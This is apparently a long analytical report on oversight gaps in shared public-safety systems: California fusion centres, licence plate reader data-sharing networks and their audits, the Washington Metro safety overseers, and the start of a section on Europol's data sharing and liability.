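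The bill, SB 1095, went into print on March 25, the day after the audit vote. Its author, Senator Pérez, wanted to stop fusion centres from helping with immigration enforcement without a judicial warrant or court order, and from taking part in racial or identity profiling. The bill would also bar immigration agencies from having offices in the centres and let elected officials inspect the centres without notice. Each year the Office of Emergency Services would send a detailed report on the centres to the state Department of Justice, which would carry out an audit and submit it to the legislature.

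The bill defines a fusion centre as "a state-owned center operated by the Office of Emergency Services" and names six, including the regional centres in San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Diego and Orange County. But the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill describes fusion centres as regional bodies that state and local entities own and operate. Cervantes's letter likewise describes the four regional centres that the state planned in 2004 as locally owned and operated.

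A regional centre might argue in court that it falls outside the law because the state does not own it. Its name on the list would count heavily against that argument, but a centre that opened later would not be on it. Also, if the Office of Emergency Services does not run the regional centres, it may depend on their goodwill for the facts it has to report.

The proposed auditor also had a conflict of interest. The state Department of Justice helps run the State Threat Assessment Center, so under the bill it would have audited a centre it partly operated, using a report from one of its partners. The committee suggested dropping this audit for a different reason. The State Auditor was about to do similar work, and legislators could choose further steps better once they had the results.

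The committee also doubted that every elected official's staff should be able to walk in unannounced, and gave the example of an aide to a school board member. Oakland Privacy, a group that backed the audit and wanted the bill amended, pointed out that California's public records law already covered the centres. The bill would have done more to reveal what the centres were doing than to stop it, since the committee's summary lists no penalty for a centre that breaks the new rules, apart from the risk of perjury for signing a false certificate.

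### Layering, secrecy or the missing statute

Secrecy is the easiest of the three explanations to test, because investigators and hackers have exposed information about the centres more than once. The Senate subcommittee publicised the confusion over grants in 2012, and the department's inspector general found much the same confusion in 2017. BlueLeaks made internal bulletins public in 2020, but two years later the Brennan Center could still find no federal body that accepted responsibility for overseeing the centres. Secrecy makes problems harder to find, but these cases suggest that even known problems don't get fixed unless somebody is responsible for fixing them.

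A founding statute could create that job and fix a centre's mission, giving an auditor a standard for judging its work. Without such a statute, centres could move from terrorism to ordinary crime and then to protests without a legislature approving each step. Officials may prefer that freedom. In 2023 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required the State Threat Assessment Center to prioritise opioid trafficking, saying police needed the flexibility to shift their priorities.

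But a statute is not enough. The 1980 regulation was already binding when federal agencies built separate systems with weaker standards, and critics accuse fusion centres of helping police to evade the Values Act. A state law also cannot give California's auditor authority over the FBI. The main problem with having no statute is that nobody has the powers a good one would grant.

The Brennan Center acknowledges that the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and police departments have targeted protesters and minority communities without needing a fusion centre. The worst reports in the Senate investigation came from officers of a single department. Layering did not cause these failures, but it made rules easier to avoid. Through a fusion centre, a San Francisco officer whose city forbids facial recognition can find a colleague under a different government to run the search.

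Proposals to improve oversight are split between federal and state government, as the centres themselves are. The Brennan Center wants Congress to appoint a special inspector general for the network, followed by a permanent federal oversight body. That body could examine how federal money, staff and databases are used in every state, and the federal government could press centres to change by threatening to withhold them. But state and local governments pay most of the bills and employ most of the staff, so a centre might give up some federal support rather than change. California's auditor, by contrast, has better access to state and local agencies than to their federal partners. An investigator would need authority from both levels of government to trace the San Francisco search or the Minnesota bomb warning from beginning to end, and neither proposal provides it.

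## Shared licence plate reader networks

American police also pool data through networks of licence plate readers. These networks consist of little more than settings in a camera company's software, and unlike a fusion centre, they have no office, staff or governor who designated them. The cameras are usually mounted on poles beside busy roads. As a car passes, the camera photographs it under infrared light, and image recognition software turns the picture of the plate into text. The system stores the text with the time, the place and a description of the car, checks it against lists of stolen and wanted vehicles, and alerts the police to any match. It also keeps the records of all the other drivers, for as long as a year in some places, so that detectives can search them later.

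In *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026), the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury, a panel of residents that examines local government, describes how agencies share licence plate reader records. Each agency groups its cameras into a network and can make it visible to other agencies, which find it on a map and request access. An administrator approves each request or sets the software to approve requests automatically. Officers at the other agency can then search the data without asking again. A single search can cover the data of hundreds of agencies and is logged at each one.

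Flock Safety, the largest provider in the United States, supplies nearly all the cameras in San Mateo County. Motorola runs a rival network. Flock stores the data, but each agency officially controls its own and decides who may see it. These decisions vary widely within the county. In April 2026, the town of Woodside shared with three other agencies, while San Bruno shared with 335.

Most of the evidence comes from California, partly because the state has a clear rule on sharing, so violations can be identified. A 2015 law, SB 34, lets a public agency share plate data only with another public agency. The state's attorney general explained in 2023 that this means California agencies, not federal ones or those of other states. The California Values Act also applies to plate data.

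### Sharing by default

Until 2025, Flock's software let Californian agencies share their data with police nationwide, although state law forbade this sharing. Flock switched the option off by default in February 2025, removed it in March and blocked new out-of-state connections in June. It left existing connections in place and encouraged customers to review them.

*Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) cites a count of 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's licence plate records by out-of-state agencies between 2024 and 2025. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and EFF (2025), complained to the city's police chief that at least 19 searches carried a note linking them to ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

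The same thing happened in smaller places. *NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1*, by the Californian advocacy group Secure Justice, examined logs from ten agencies in the far north of the state and found out-of-state or federal searches in nine. Houston's police searched the data of one small city, Auburn, 991,211 times, more than any Californian agency did. They were searching the whole network, which included Auburn, and probably had no interest in the city itself.

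Mountain View, California, lost control of its licence plate data to other agencies in the state. Without the city's knowledge, a feature called "statewide lookup" had been on for 29 of its 30 cameras since they were installed. More than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches, according to a City of Berkeley (2026) memo. The police chief shut down every camera in February 2026, and the council ended the contract three weeks later.

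Restrictive sharing settings did not always prevent out-of-state access. The Simi Valley Police Department found in its own audit that it had configured its system to share only within California. But Flock acknowledged that out-of-state agencies had been able to access police networks in Ventura County, which includes Simi Valley.

Responsibility is fragmented in these cases. The law makes each police force answerable for who sees its data, but the company decides which settings exist and what their defaults are.

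### Chico's signed agreements

In Chico, a northern California city that uses Motorola cameras, the police policy manual allowed data sharing with federal agencies and three neighbouring states once the recipient signed a memorandum. *Chico PD granted ICE, Border Patrol, access to its ALPR data*, an investigation by the local news site ChicoSol, found that ICE had had access since February 2024. By July 2026, 20 federal agencies and more than 80 agencies from other states could search the data.

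Neither the police nor the city government noticed this until ChicoSol filed a public records request and the police began putting together their answer. The police cut off the outside agencies on July 8, about two weeks after the request. The chief, Billy Aldridge, said the memorandums had allowed use only for criminal investigations. He could not say where the policy had come from, and thought the wording might have come from Lexipol, a company that supplies police manuals. That uncertainty makes it hard to follow Dennis Thompson's advice to find out who made which decision.

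Aldridge said in July that federal agencies had searched the system but that the audit had so far found no case in which they got a result. The department's 19-page report of September 18 confirmed that federal immigration authorities had used the cameras as recently as that summer, according to American Community Media's *Chico PD Confirms ICE Access, Data Loss in New Report* (2026). Myers (2026) reported in *Chico PD lost access to ALPR data* that the department lost access to some of its own camera data when it switched off outside sharing. If the missing records include plates that federal agents looked up, it may be impossible to establish what they saw.

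The consequences for Chico have been slight so far. NSPR (2026) reported that a councilmember proposed having an outside expert check the police's findings, but the council then put off a decision on an oversight committee. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has sued one city, El Cajon, which openly defied the law by refusing to stop sharing data with outsiders, and that case was still in court in August 2026. Chico broke what looks like the same rule for more than two years, but has mostly had to answer to a small news site.

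### Searches on someone else's behalf

Even when direct access is closed, an outsider can phone an officer in California, who runs the search and reads out the result. The San Mateo grand jury calls this "side-sharing". The log correctly records a search by a Californian agency, but it has no field for who received the result.

San Francisco's police found a chain of this kind during a routine audit in May 2026. Federal and out-of-state agencies had sent requests to the Western States Information Network, which gives police forces analytical support. Its analysts ran the searches through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion centre that San Francisco had authorised to use the city's data. The centre had let the analysts use its access overnight, according to California Insider's *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*. Chief Derrick Lew, who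 cut off both organisations' access, told the San Francisco Police Commission (2026) that the analysts had not known about the Californian law.

The audit counted 299 improper searches over about a year, none of them run by a San Francisco officer. The agencies that made the requests may not have broken any law that applied to them, and the fusion centre can say that it only lent out a login. The police said that none of the searches mentioned immigration and that ICE was not among the agencies involved. KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026) reported that the police could not say which searches had found a car, and so did not know what information had been shared.

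Each request also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. This is a good test of Scott's idea that overlapping watchers catch what others miss. Hundreds of police forces had a year to spot the same searches, and if any did so before San Francisco, the searches still continued.

The city's Human Rights Commission then investigated. It found no breach of the city's sanctuary rules, which limit help for immigration enforcement, but recommended five changes, including deleting the data after 30 days (Daly and Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *City report on Flock cameras finds no sanctuary violation by SFPD*). Mayor Daniel Lurie adopted some of these changes in September. Officers must now give an incident number and a reason for every search, and they lose access to records after 30 days (KQED,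 *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions*).

Removing access to the photographs is a weaker safeguard than deleting them. Solinsky Duryea (2026) pointed out in *Mayor’s ‘strong’ policies leave police with Flock photos longer* that the police still keep the photographs longer than other Bay Area cities do, citing a 2023 city ordinance that the city's supervisors could amend. The new rules on incident numbers and access also apply to San Francisco's own officers, who did not run the searches that caused the scandal.

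### Data beyond the county line

Flock's sharing permissions do not pass down a chain. If Alder shares with Birch and Birch shares with Cedar, Cedar cannot search Alder's records. But this limits only who can search the records, so an officer in Birch can still copy a result and send it to anyone.

Monroe County, New York, shows how little an owner can do about that. In *Monroe County Is Sharing License Plate Reader Data With 392 Agencies*, county legislator Barnhart (2026) describes what the sheriff's office told legislators. As of October 27, 392 agencies in 20 states could search the county's data through Motorola's network. An agency that runs a search without choosing a state gets results from every agency that shares with it. Many of the 392 have agreements to help ICE enforce immigration law.

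Barnhart's complaint concerns an assurance the office gave in 2025 that immigration authorities would not get the data without an underlying criminal investigation. She does not accuse the office of breaking a law. The office replied that it has no agreements with federal agencies and that only one search with a hit was for a federal agency, the FBI. But the chief deputy, Michael Fowler, conceded that he cannot know what the other agencies do with the data. He also cannot screen their searches in advance because Motorola's system does not allow it, and he has asked the company to add that feature.

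He could already drop the agencies that work with ICE, but he says the risks outweigh the benefits. So the missing feature explains only part of the problem. The forum also worked, up to a point. Legislators asked questions, got a fairly candid answer and could now pass a law, but Barnhart doubts that most of her own party's members would vote for one.

Sometimes the data itself moves to a second database. Stanley (2026), in *Are Police in Your Community Laundering License Plate Data*, uses documents obtained by the news site 404 Media and the creator of HaveIBeenFlocked to describe a federal programme against drug trafficking. The programme, which has 33 regional branches under a White House office, collects plate data from local cameras and stores it on federal servers, where other federal, state and local agencies can search it. In Georgia, a city that wants cameras on state roads must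 first agree in writing to send its data to the programme.

A city in Georgia that hands over its data is therefore following a rule, and it is hard to say whether anyone has broken one. It is also unclear how many places take part or who is in charge of the data. The Drug Enforcement Administration has argued in court that open records laws do not cover the programme's records. A sheriff's office in North Carolina refused a request because the data was held in a federal database in Houston. Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, wants residents to ask their police whether they contribute, and would prefer to get rid of the cameras altogether. A city can later stop sending data, but that does not delete the copies of what it has already sent.

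### A public board in San Diego County

San Diego County has a different model, the Automated Regional Justice Information System (ARJIS). Local governments created it by agreement to share crime records, as a joint powers agency, California's version of a joint authority. Dozens of local, state and federal agencies use the system. It now belongs to the San Diego Association of Governments, whose board consists of elected officials from the county and its cities. The board meets in public and adopts written policies for the tools its members share.

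One of those tools was face recognition. From about 2012, officers across the county used phones and tablets to photograph people and compare the images with the sheriff's booking photographs. ARJIS shut the system down for all its members at once at the end of 2019, because a new state law barred police, for three years, from using face recognition with cameras that officers wear or carry.

The public board gave the state one body to deal with and residents a meeting to attend, though it did not end the programme on its own initiative. A vendor's network has no such meeting, but the vendor can act faster. Flock ended nationwide sharing for all its Californian customers within weeks. It could do so because it controls the software, which also lets it make changes its customers dislike. Secure Justice complains that Flock's contracts let the company alter the platform without a city's approval.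 Only one of the 14 contracts that the San Mateo grand jury reviewed required Flock to follow California's rules on plate data.

A dissatisfied city's main recourse is to end its contract. By the ACLU's count, more than 200 cities ended contracts with Flock and similar companies in the first nine months of 2026. Losing contracts hurts the companies, but a city that leaves also gives up its cameras.

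A public board controls only its own system, however. The San Diego sheriff's department was part of a publicly run network, but according to LAist's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE*, it was one of several departments that searched plate data for federal immigration and border agencies in May 2025. Those searches broke state law more than 100 times in a month across Southern California.

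Neither model has a good way to decide who pays for harm. Drivers have filed a class action against Flock, and the head of Secure Justice has said he will sue San Francisco again. The contracts cap Flock's liability, so a city that loses in court may struggle to recover the money from the company whose settings were at fault. Drivers would also have trouble proving injury, because the logs do not record who ended up with the information.

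### Why police want to share

Suspects rarely stay in one jurisdiction. The Monroe County sheriff's office justifies its wide network by pointing to the trafficking of guns and people through the eastern states. When Elizabeth Latimer, a defence lawyer in Chico, reported her car stolen, the police traced it to another town about five and a half hours later. She was glad to have it back but "frightened" by how precisely they had tracked it.

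San Francisco's leaders credit the cameras with a fall in crime. Car thefts there fell by almost 59 percent and break-ins by more than 82 percent between January to August 2022 and the same months of 2026, according to NPR's *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?* (2026). But the city only began using Flock in 2024, so the comparison includes about two years without it. Even if the cameras caused much of the fall, that does not show that sharing their data with hundreds of agencies helped.

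Police forces themselves disagree about how widely to share plate data. Some in San Mateo County told the grand jury that broad access suited the crimes they deal with, while others thought that sharing too widely would solve no more crimes and could lose them public support. The county sheriff cut sharing back to adjacent counties in February 2026. The argument for sharing with neighbours seems strong to me only within the distance stolen cars usually travel, and nobody has published good evidence on how much adding a three-hundredth agency helps.

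### What search logs can catch

After San Francisco's audit, a Flock spokesman said that the logs had exposed the problem and that "this is how accountability is designed to work". He has a point, because without logs the police would not have found the 299 searches and Secure Justice could not have counted Houston's.

The 299 searches were 0.005 percent of the total, however, which implies about six million searches a year, or some 16,000 a day. Nobody can check that many by hand, so auditors depend on the reasons that users type in. The San Mateo grand jury found that 13.1 percent of one local agency's searches in 2025 had only "Investigation" as the reason. The word "warrant" could mean a Californian judge's warrant or one that ICE issued itself. The Riverside sheriff's office logged four searches as "hsinvest", which looks like a reference to Homeland Security Investigations, part of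 ICE. The office told reporters that the searches were for narcotics cases and had nothing to do with a federal agency, according to The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025), but auditors can't verify this from the log.

Better forms help somewhat. San Diego's city police have required a case number and a specific crime since January 2024, and Flock added a standard list of offences in December 2025. But police forces in California have no common case system, so San Francisco cannot look up a case number that another force enters. Flock's list leaves out immigration offences in California, which reminds users of the law but does not stop a dishonest user from picking another offence.

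San Francisco probably found its 299 searches because the analysts did not know they were doing anything wrong. The log entries named the agencies that had requested the searches, and an analyst knowingly breaking the law would have left those names out. Audits of this kind are therefore better at catching unknowing violations than deliberate ones. They are still useful, since ignorance seems to explain much of what went wrong in California.

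Somebody also has to read the logs. The California State Auditor (2020) found that police forces were failing to monitor how their officers used plate readers. Six years later the San Mateo grand jury found many of the same failings, and four of the 17 agencies in its comparison gave it no audit reports. The grand jury can make councils reply within 90 days, but a council may reject its recommendations as long as it explains why.

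### The police groups' proposal

In October 2026 the associations of California's police chiefs, sheriffs and rank-and-file officers jointly proposed a remedy. Its main parts are annual certification, audits by the state Department of Justice and a new criminal offence for misuse (Putman, 2026, *Calif. law enforcement groups propose ALPR policy framework*). Police rarely ask for outside auditors, but these groups had a reason to act because many cities were cancelling contracts.

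The state audits look like the most useful part. A state auditor could compare the logs of many agencies with the requests that reached a fusion centre by phone or email, which San Francisco could not do alone. Certification would achieve less if agencies only declare their own compliance. Chico's police could have certified in good faith that they were following their policy, even though the policy itself was the problem.

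A criminal offence would make a named person responsible, which is rare in these networks. Its effect would depend on whether prosecutors had to prove that the person knew the search was illegal. If they did, the offence would not have applied to the analysts in the San Francisco case. Without that requirement, an officer could be charged for following a manual that the chief had approved.

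## Washington Metro: a joint safety overseer that failed and its replacement

California's police groups want outside audits of a network that has had little outside oversight. The subway in Washington, DC, has had outside safety oversight for decades, but the first overseer failed. Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia created the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority in 1967 through an interstate compact, a binding agreement between states that Congress approves. The authority opened its first five subway stations in 1976 and now has 98. Most people call both the authority and its trains Metro.

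The same three governments have also set up Metro's safety overseer twice. The first, the Tri-State Oversight Committee, could only ask Metro to fix problems, while its replacement, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), can shut the subway down. Because the members stayed the same while the powers changed, comparing the two is a fair way to examine whether joint membership or weak powers caused the first body's failure, although much else changed at the same time.

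### The Tri-State Oversight Committee

In 1991 Congress set up a programme, in force from 1997, that made states responsible for the safety of rail transit within their borders and required each to have an oversight agency. Christopher Hart chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In *Testimony of the Honorable Christopher A. Hart* (2016), he told a House hearing that this arrangement was especially hard for Metro, the only American transit system that involves three jurisdictions.

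The three governments' transport departments formed the committee by signing a memorandum of understanding. A memorandum can commit its signatories to work together, but it doesn't give them the power to punish anyone. The committee reviewed Metro's safety practices every three years, and Metro then had to write a corrective action plan for each problem. If Metro neglected a plan, the committee had no legal power to fine it or take a train out of service.

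The committee was also slow. WTOP's *Feds* describes an audit of the committee published in June 2015 by the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which distributes federal money to transit systems. The committee had few full-time staff, and all three governments had to approve its findings before it could issue them. It left some corrective plans and accident investigations unreviewed for months or years, and 87 investigations were still open. The auditors credited the committee for some of its work, such as going beyond federal requirements in its reviews of large projects like the new Silver Line.

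The approval rule let each government veto criticism of a subway it helped pay for. A government that disliked a finding could hold it up without objecting, by delaying its approval. The auditors blamed the rule for part of the backlog, though they did not accuse anyone of stalling on purpose.

### Fort Totten and L'Enfant Plaza

On June 22, 2009, a track circuit near Fort Totten station failed. The automatic control system used track circuits to locate trains, so it could no longer detect a train that had stopped on the line. It kept sending speed commands to the train behind until the two collided. Nine people died, including the driver of the second train, and 52 went to hospital.

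After near-collisions at Rosslyn in 2005, Metro had a better test for track circuits, but it never made sure that staff used it across the whole system. In *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the committee's chair, the NTSB concluded that the test would have found the faulty circuit before the crash. The NTSB sent the letter to the Virginia state agency where the chair worked.

According to the letter, Metro still had not finished 48 corrective plans from the committee's audits by February 2010, including nine that dated from 2004. Two concerned the Rosslyn incidents, and 15 concerned investigators' recommendations after earlier accidents. So the committee already knew about many of Metro's problems. It was also failing at parts of its job that needed no extra powers. Federal auditors found in 2005 and again in 2007 that it was not reviewing and approving Metro's plans on time.

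The investigators named the failed circuit and the neglected test as the probable cause. They listed six contributing factors, including the committee's "ineffective oversight and lack of safety oversight authority". The list also included ineffective oversight by Metro's own board and the FTA's lack of authority to oversee transit safety, which Congress had never given it.

The second accident came on January 12, 2015, when a short circuit filled a tunnel near L'Enfant Plaza station with smoke. A train with about 380 passengers was trapped there. One passenger died and 91 people were injured. NTSB's *L'Enfant Plaza Station Electrical Arcing and Smoke Accident* (2016) describes a series of failures. A loose wire kept the first smoke alarm from reaching the control centre. Following Metro's normal practice, controllers told the driver of a train carrying passengers to look for the smoke. Nobody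 had trained the controllers to set the ventilation fans, and the fans they turned on pulled smoke over the trapped train and into the station.

This time the investigators included the overseers in the probable cause. Poor maintenance practices had led to the short circuit, and the investigators said those practices persisted because senior managers had not dealt with foreseeable risks and because the committee and the FTA had overseen Metro inadequately. They said the committee lacked resources, technical capacity and enforcement authority. They also criticised the structure of the executive committee meant to guide it, and its failure to give effective guidance.

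The committee's lack of power was only part of the problem. More staff and better leadership would have helped it review plans on time, but Metro could still have ignored the committee.

### A federal takeover and a missed deadline

Congress had already decided that bodies like the Tri-State Oversight Committee were too weak. A 2012 law required every state with a rail transit system to have an overseer that was legally and financially independent of that system, with enough authority and staff to do the job. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) would certify each overseer, and in 2013 the FTA told the committee that it did not qualify.

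The governors of Maryland and Virginia and the mayor of Washington replied with a proposal for a new safety commission. Hart complained that their plan did not explain how the commission would get legal authority across three jurisdictions. Two years later the commission still did not exist, and the FTA's auditors wrote that the three governments had not shown "the sense of urgency" that Metro's safety record called for.

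The FTA began overseeing Metro directly in October 2015, according to *Testimony of David L. Mayer, PhD* (Mayer, 2019), by the new commission's first chief executive, although the commission's own timeline puts the takeover in June. The NTSB thought the FTA lacked the authority, expertise and resources to oversee a subway directly, and would have preferred the Federal Railroad Administration, which already had track standards and the power to enforce them.

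A derailment near East Falls Church in July 2016 supported that view. The wooden ties under the rails had rotted, and the rails had spread nearly two inches further apart than Metro's limit. Metro's inspectors had recorded the bad ties in every monthly report since January 2015, yet trains kept running over them. Metro had 16,828 open track defects at the time, some almost eight years old. The investigators again named inadequate safety oversight as part of the probable cause.

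By then a single federal agency, the FTA, had been in charge for about nine months. That was too short a time to clear such a backlog, and most of the neglect began before the agency took over. But the FTA also had no minimum track standards to enforce, a problem unrelated to the number of governments involved.

The federal government had also given the three governments until February 9, 2017 to have a qualifying overseer in place, or risk losing $15 million in federal money for transit systems across all three jurisdictions. Hart testified in December 2016 that Maryland and Virginia had already said they would miss the deadline. He doubted that another joint commission would fix Metro's oversight promptly.

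Washington's law creating the commission took effect on February 10, 2017, one day after the deadline. Virginia and Maryland followed in March with identical laws, and Congress consented in August. The proposal had been around for years, so the threat to funding probably influenced the timing a lot. The FTA certified the commission in March 2019, almost ten years after the Fort Totten crash.

Joint membership caused some of that delay. A single state could have replaced its overseer with one law, but replacing Metro's required three matching laws and an act of Congress, so the change had to wait for the slowest legislature.

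### What the new commission can do

Hart, who had doubted the plan, became the commission's first chair. According to WMSC's *Who We Are*, each of the three governments appoints two commissioners and one alternate, all of whom need relevant expertise. The commission employs its own specialists in areas such as signals, track and electrical power. It can inspect Metro's property, read its databases and issue subpoenas. It can also impose fines, take a vehicle or an employee out of service, close all or part of the subway, and order Metro to spend money on safety first.

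The commission also has to account for its work to more people than the committee did. It holds public meetings and sends a yearly report to the two governors, the mayor, the three legislatures, Metro's board and the FTA. The FTA audits the commission at least every three years and can withhold transit money from the region if it fails.

Metro is not allowed to fund the commission. Federal grants can cover up to 80 percent of eligible costs, and the three governments split the rest equally. The commission is independent of Metro, but its members come from governments with a stake in keeping the trains running. WMSC's *Minutes* (2026) list Chris Conklin as chair in April 2026. Conklin also runs the transport department of Montgomery County, Maryland, which Metro serves. Another commissioner, Devin Rouse, once sat on Metro's board. These connections give the commissioners the inside knowledge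 that Dennis Thompson wanted overseers to have, but may make them less independent.

The commission took over 101 corrective plans in March 2019, many of them older than the federal takeover. In October, Mayer told Congress that the commission had closed 39. It had also rewritten many others, so the number of open plans is at best a rough guide to how much Metro had fixed.

### Withdrawing the 7000-series trains

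The commission's biggest test came on October 12, 2021, when a Blue Line train from the 7000-series, Metro's newest, derailed near Arlington Cemetery station. The wheels on one axle had moved outward, so they no longer sat properly on the rails. Inspectors then found similar defects on other cars. On October 17 the commission ordered Metro to take all 748 cars in the series, more than half of its fleet, out of passenger service.

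Metro could return the cars to service only under a plan the commission had approved. On December 29 the commission noticed that some cars were carrying passengers without having met the plan's inspection criteria. It issued a second order the same day, keeping the whole series out of service until Metro had a revised plan. The first order would not have been enough without staff who checked the trains.

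WMSC's *Acceptance and Close out of 2021 7000-Series Railcar Orders* (2026) lists what Metro changed after the derailment. Metro rebuilt every axle with a tighter fit, trained mechanics to measure the wheels and gave them calibrated digital gauges. Its engineers also began regularly reviewing track data that some of the trains collected. The commission closed both orders on August 7, 2026, almost five years after the accident, on condition that the changes stay in place.

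This response was better than the one after Rosslyn, though both incidents exposed a potentially deadly technical fault without killing anyone. Under the commission, the suspect trains were out of service within five days, whereas under the committee Metro had a test for the fault but did not use it everywhere, and two of the related plans were still open five years later.

The order left passengers with crowded trains for months. It also did not settle who should pay for the faulty wheels. Metro and the manufacturer, Kawasaki, argued over that and other contract issues until February 2026, when WMATA (2026) announced a settlement. The NTSB had not assigned responsibility for the wheel movement. The commission can fine Metro, but the powers that Mayer described to Congress do not include ordering anyone to compensate injured passengers.

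### Metro's objections

Metro has challenged the commission more than once. Mass Transit's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission* records that in January 2023 Metro successfully appealed a directive to pull about 50 train operators from service over gaps in their training. Such challenges are not necessarily a bad sign, because a body that can take 50 people off their jobs at short notice should have to defend its reasons.

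A longer dispute began in February 2024, when the commission asked for documents for an audit of Metro's fitness-for-duty and occupational health programmes, which cover areas such as drug and alcohol testing. Metro had cooperated with 21 earlier audits, including one on fitness for duty, but it refused most of this request. The commission issued a subpoena in April, received only some of the documents, and went to federal court in October. That December, it published a two-page audit report explaining why the audit had not taken place (WMSC, 2025).

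A magistrate judge ruled for the commission two days later. Metro objected, and in January 2026 it won a pause until a district judge could decide. The commission says its compact and federal rules plainly allow the audit, while Metro disputes the commission's authority over worker safety and related areas. Most of the public detail comes from the commission, which is a party to the dispute, but the magistrate's ruling supports its reading of the law.

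The dispute spread to worker safety in April 2024, when Metro told the commission that it would stop submitting material for several corrective plans. One of them dealt with falls. During an audit, commission staff had watched an employee climb on top of a maintenance machine without any fall protection. Metro had agreed to set up a protection programme, then missed four deadlines in a row. The commission sent a notice of non-compliance in April 2025 and another in September, when Metro had still not complied.

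The commission could fine Metro for failing to provide documents, but Metro runs on fares and public subsidies, so passengers and taxpayers would pay the fine, including taxpayers of the three governments that appoint the commission. Threatening to close a line would put more pressure on Metro, but it would be far out of proportion to a missing set of documents. The commission therefore has few good options when Metro doesn't answer.

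The Tri-State committee could not have taken Metro to court in this way. Even so, nearly two years passed between the first request and the magistrate's ruling, and Metro did not have to hand over the remaining documents while the objection was pending.

### The federal audit of 2024 and the record since

FTA's *State Safety Oversight Audit of Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC)* (2024) found that the commission had breached the federal rules in one way, by not keeping accurate schedules for Metro's corrective plans. Of the 72 open plans, 15 had no current schedule and 11 were more than six months late. The FTA's 2007 audit of the Tri-State committee produced 12 findings, eight of them for breaking the rules, and its 2015 audit produced 11. The gap is large, although the numbers are not strictly comparable because the rules changed in between.

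The auditors were also "concerned with the tension" between the commission and Metro. The two organisations talked every day, but sometimes had to turn to formal proceedings when talking did not resolve their disagreements. Some tension is probably healthy, since an overseer that never causes any may not be examining the organisation closely enough. But the tension becomes a safety problem when a legal dispute over documents leads Metro to stop work on fall protection.

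According to the audit, the commission does not formally carry out its own accident investigations. Metro investigates its own accidents and usually writes the first account of them, and the commission adopts the report. Mayer said in 2019 that his small staff had to rely on Metro for much of this work, though they could attend interviews and reject a poor report.

The commission's staff sometimes notice problems before Metro does. In July 2024, while routinely listening to Metro's radio traffic, they noticed that a train might have passed a red signal. They alerted Metro's director of safety investigations. The control centre heard about it some 20 minutes later, after Metro had confirmed it. Colin Scott expected overlapping overseers to catch problems in this way.

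The commission's report on 2025, WMSC (2026), lists 2,782 safety events reported by Metro, up from 1,071 in 2024. Of the 2025 events, 1,904 were trains that stopped beyond the end of a platform, which became much more common as Metro brought back automatic driving. These can be dangerous, because passengers may be unable to get out in an emergency, but they are not crashes. Trains passed red signals, which is more worrying, 11 times in 2025, compared with 14 in 2024 and nine in 2023. These numbers are too small to show a trend.

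Metro finished 44 corrective plans during the year. For one of them, it was late in working out how much weight 84 of its bridges could carry, and it completed the work after the commission sent a notice of non-compliance. Such notices sometimes work, at least when Metro accepts that the commission has the right to send them.

By August 2026 the commission had an acting chief executive, Sharmila Samarasinghe. The federal government was also still involved. FTA's *Focused Agency Safety Plan Audit Final Report* (2026) came from an audit of Metro itself rather than of its overseer.

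### How much the new powers explain

Metro also changed in ways that had little to do with its overseer. It got new general managers in 2015 and 2022. In 2017 it retired its oldest cars, after investigators blamed their weak construction for some of the deaths and injuries at Fort Totten. In 2018 the three governments agreed to give it about $500 million a year for repairs and equipment. These changes should have made the subway safer even if the committee had stayed.

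Accident records can't separate these causes. The NTSB investigated 14 Metro accidents between 1982 and 2016, more than half of which happened between 2006 and 2014. Serious accidents are so rare and so clustered that several years without one could be luck.

The overseer also changed in several ways at once. Along with enforcement powers, the commission gained its own staff, a firm legal basis and freedom from the rule that three governments had to approve each finding. Money may have mattered less than it seems, since by the time of the 2024 audit the commission had spent only about $8 million of the $18 million in federal grants available to it since 2013.

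Federal pressure is the hardest factor to set aside, because it helped create the commission and still backs it. Massachusetts suggests that an overseer can need this pressure even when only one state runs it. The FTA reviewed the safety of Boston's transit system in 2022 and put the state's overseer, the Department of Public Utilities, under a special directive. The FTA did not close the last of its directives until September 2026, according to Metro Magazine's *FTA Ends Direct Oversight of MBTA Safety Actions* (2026).

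The commission's own record is better evidence that enforcement power matters, because the overseer and its members stay the same across cases. Metro complied when the commission ordered the 7000-series cars out of service, and a second order stopped some cars that had returned too early. But Metro resisted for months or years when the commission could only send notices or wait for a judge. The cases differ in other ways, since Metro accepted the commission's authority over trains but not over occupational health. They still suggest that the wording of an overseer's powers matters more than the number of governments behind it.

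Metro's radios show the limits of these powers. After the L'Enfant Plaza accident, the NTSB found that Metro had known about problems with an emergency radio system and had not fixed them. Radio or other communication failures came up in 64 of the commission's investigations between April 2019 and July 2024. Work on a replacement radio system began in 2015 and should finish in 2027. The commission could close the subway until the new radios are ready, but that would leave hundreds of thousands of people without a train. It has instead pressed Metro to speed up the work.

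## Europol: a shared police database with shared liability

Washington's subway overseer can close a line, but it cannot order Metro to compensate an injured passenger. The law governing Europol, the European Union's police agency, addresses compensation directly. If Europol and a national police force mishandle someone's data while working together, they are jointly and severally liable, so the victim does not have to prove which one was at fault.

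Europol gives the EU's 27 member states a place to pool and analyse data. It cannot arrest anyone or search a home, because those powers stay with the states.

### How data reaches Europol

Suppose a detective in Lisbon seizes a drug suspect's phone and wants to know whether police in other countries have come across any of its contacts. She gives the data to Portugal's Europol national unit, the office that handles the country's dealings with the agency. The unit sends it to Europol over the agency's secure messaging network. Europol's analysts compare it with data from other countries, find one of the phone numbers in a Spanish case and send Spain a report. Spanish police then decide whether to arrest the number's owner.

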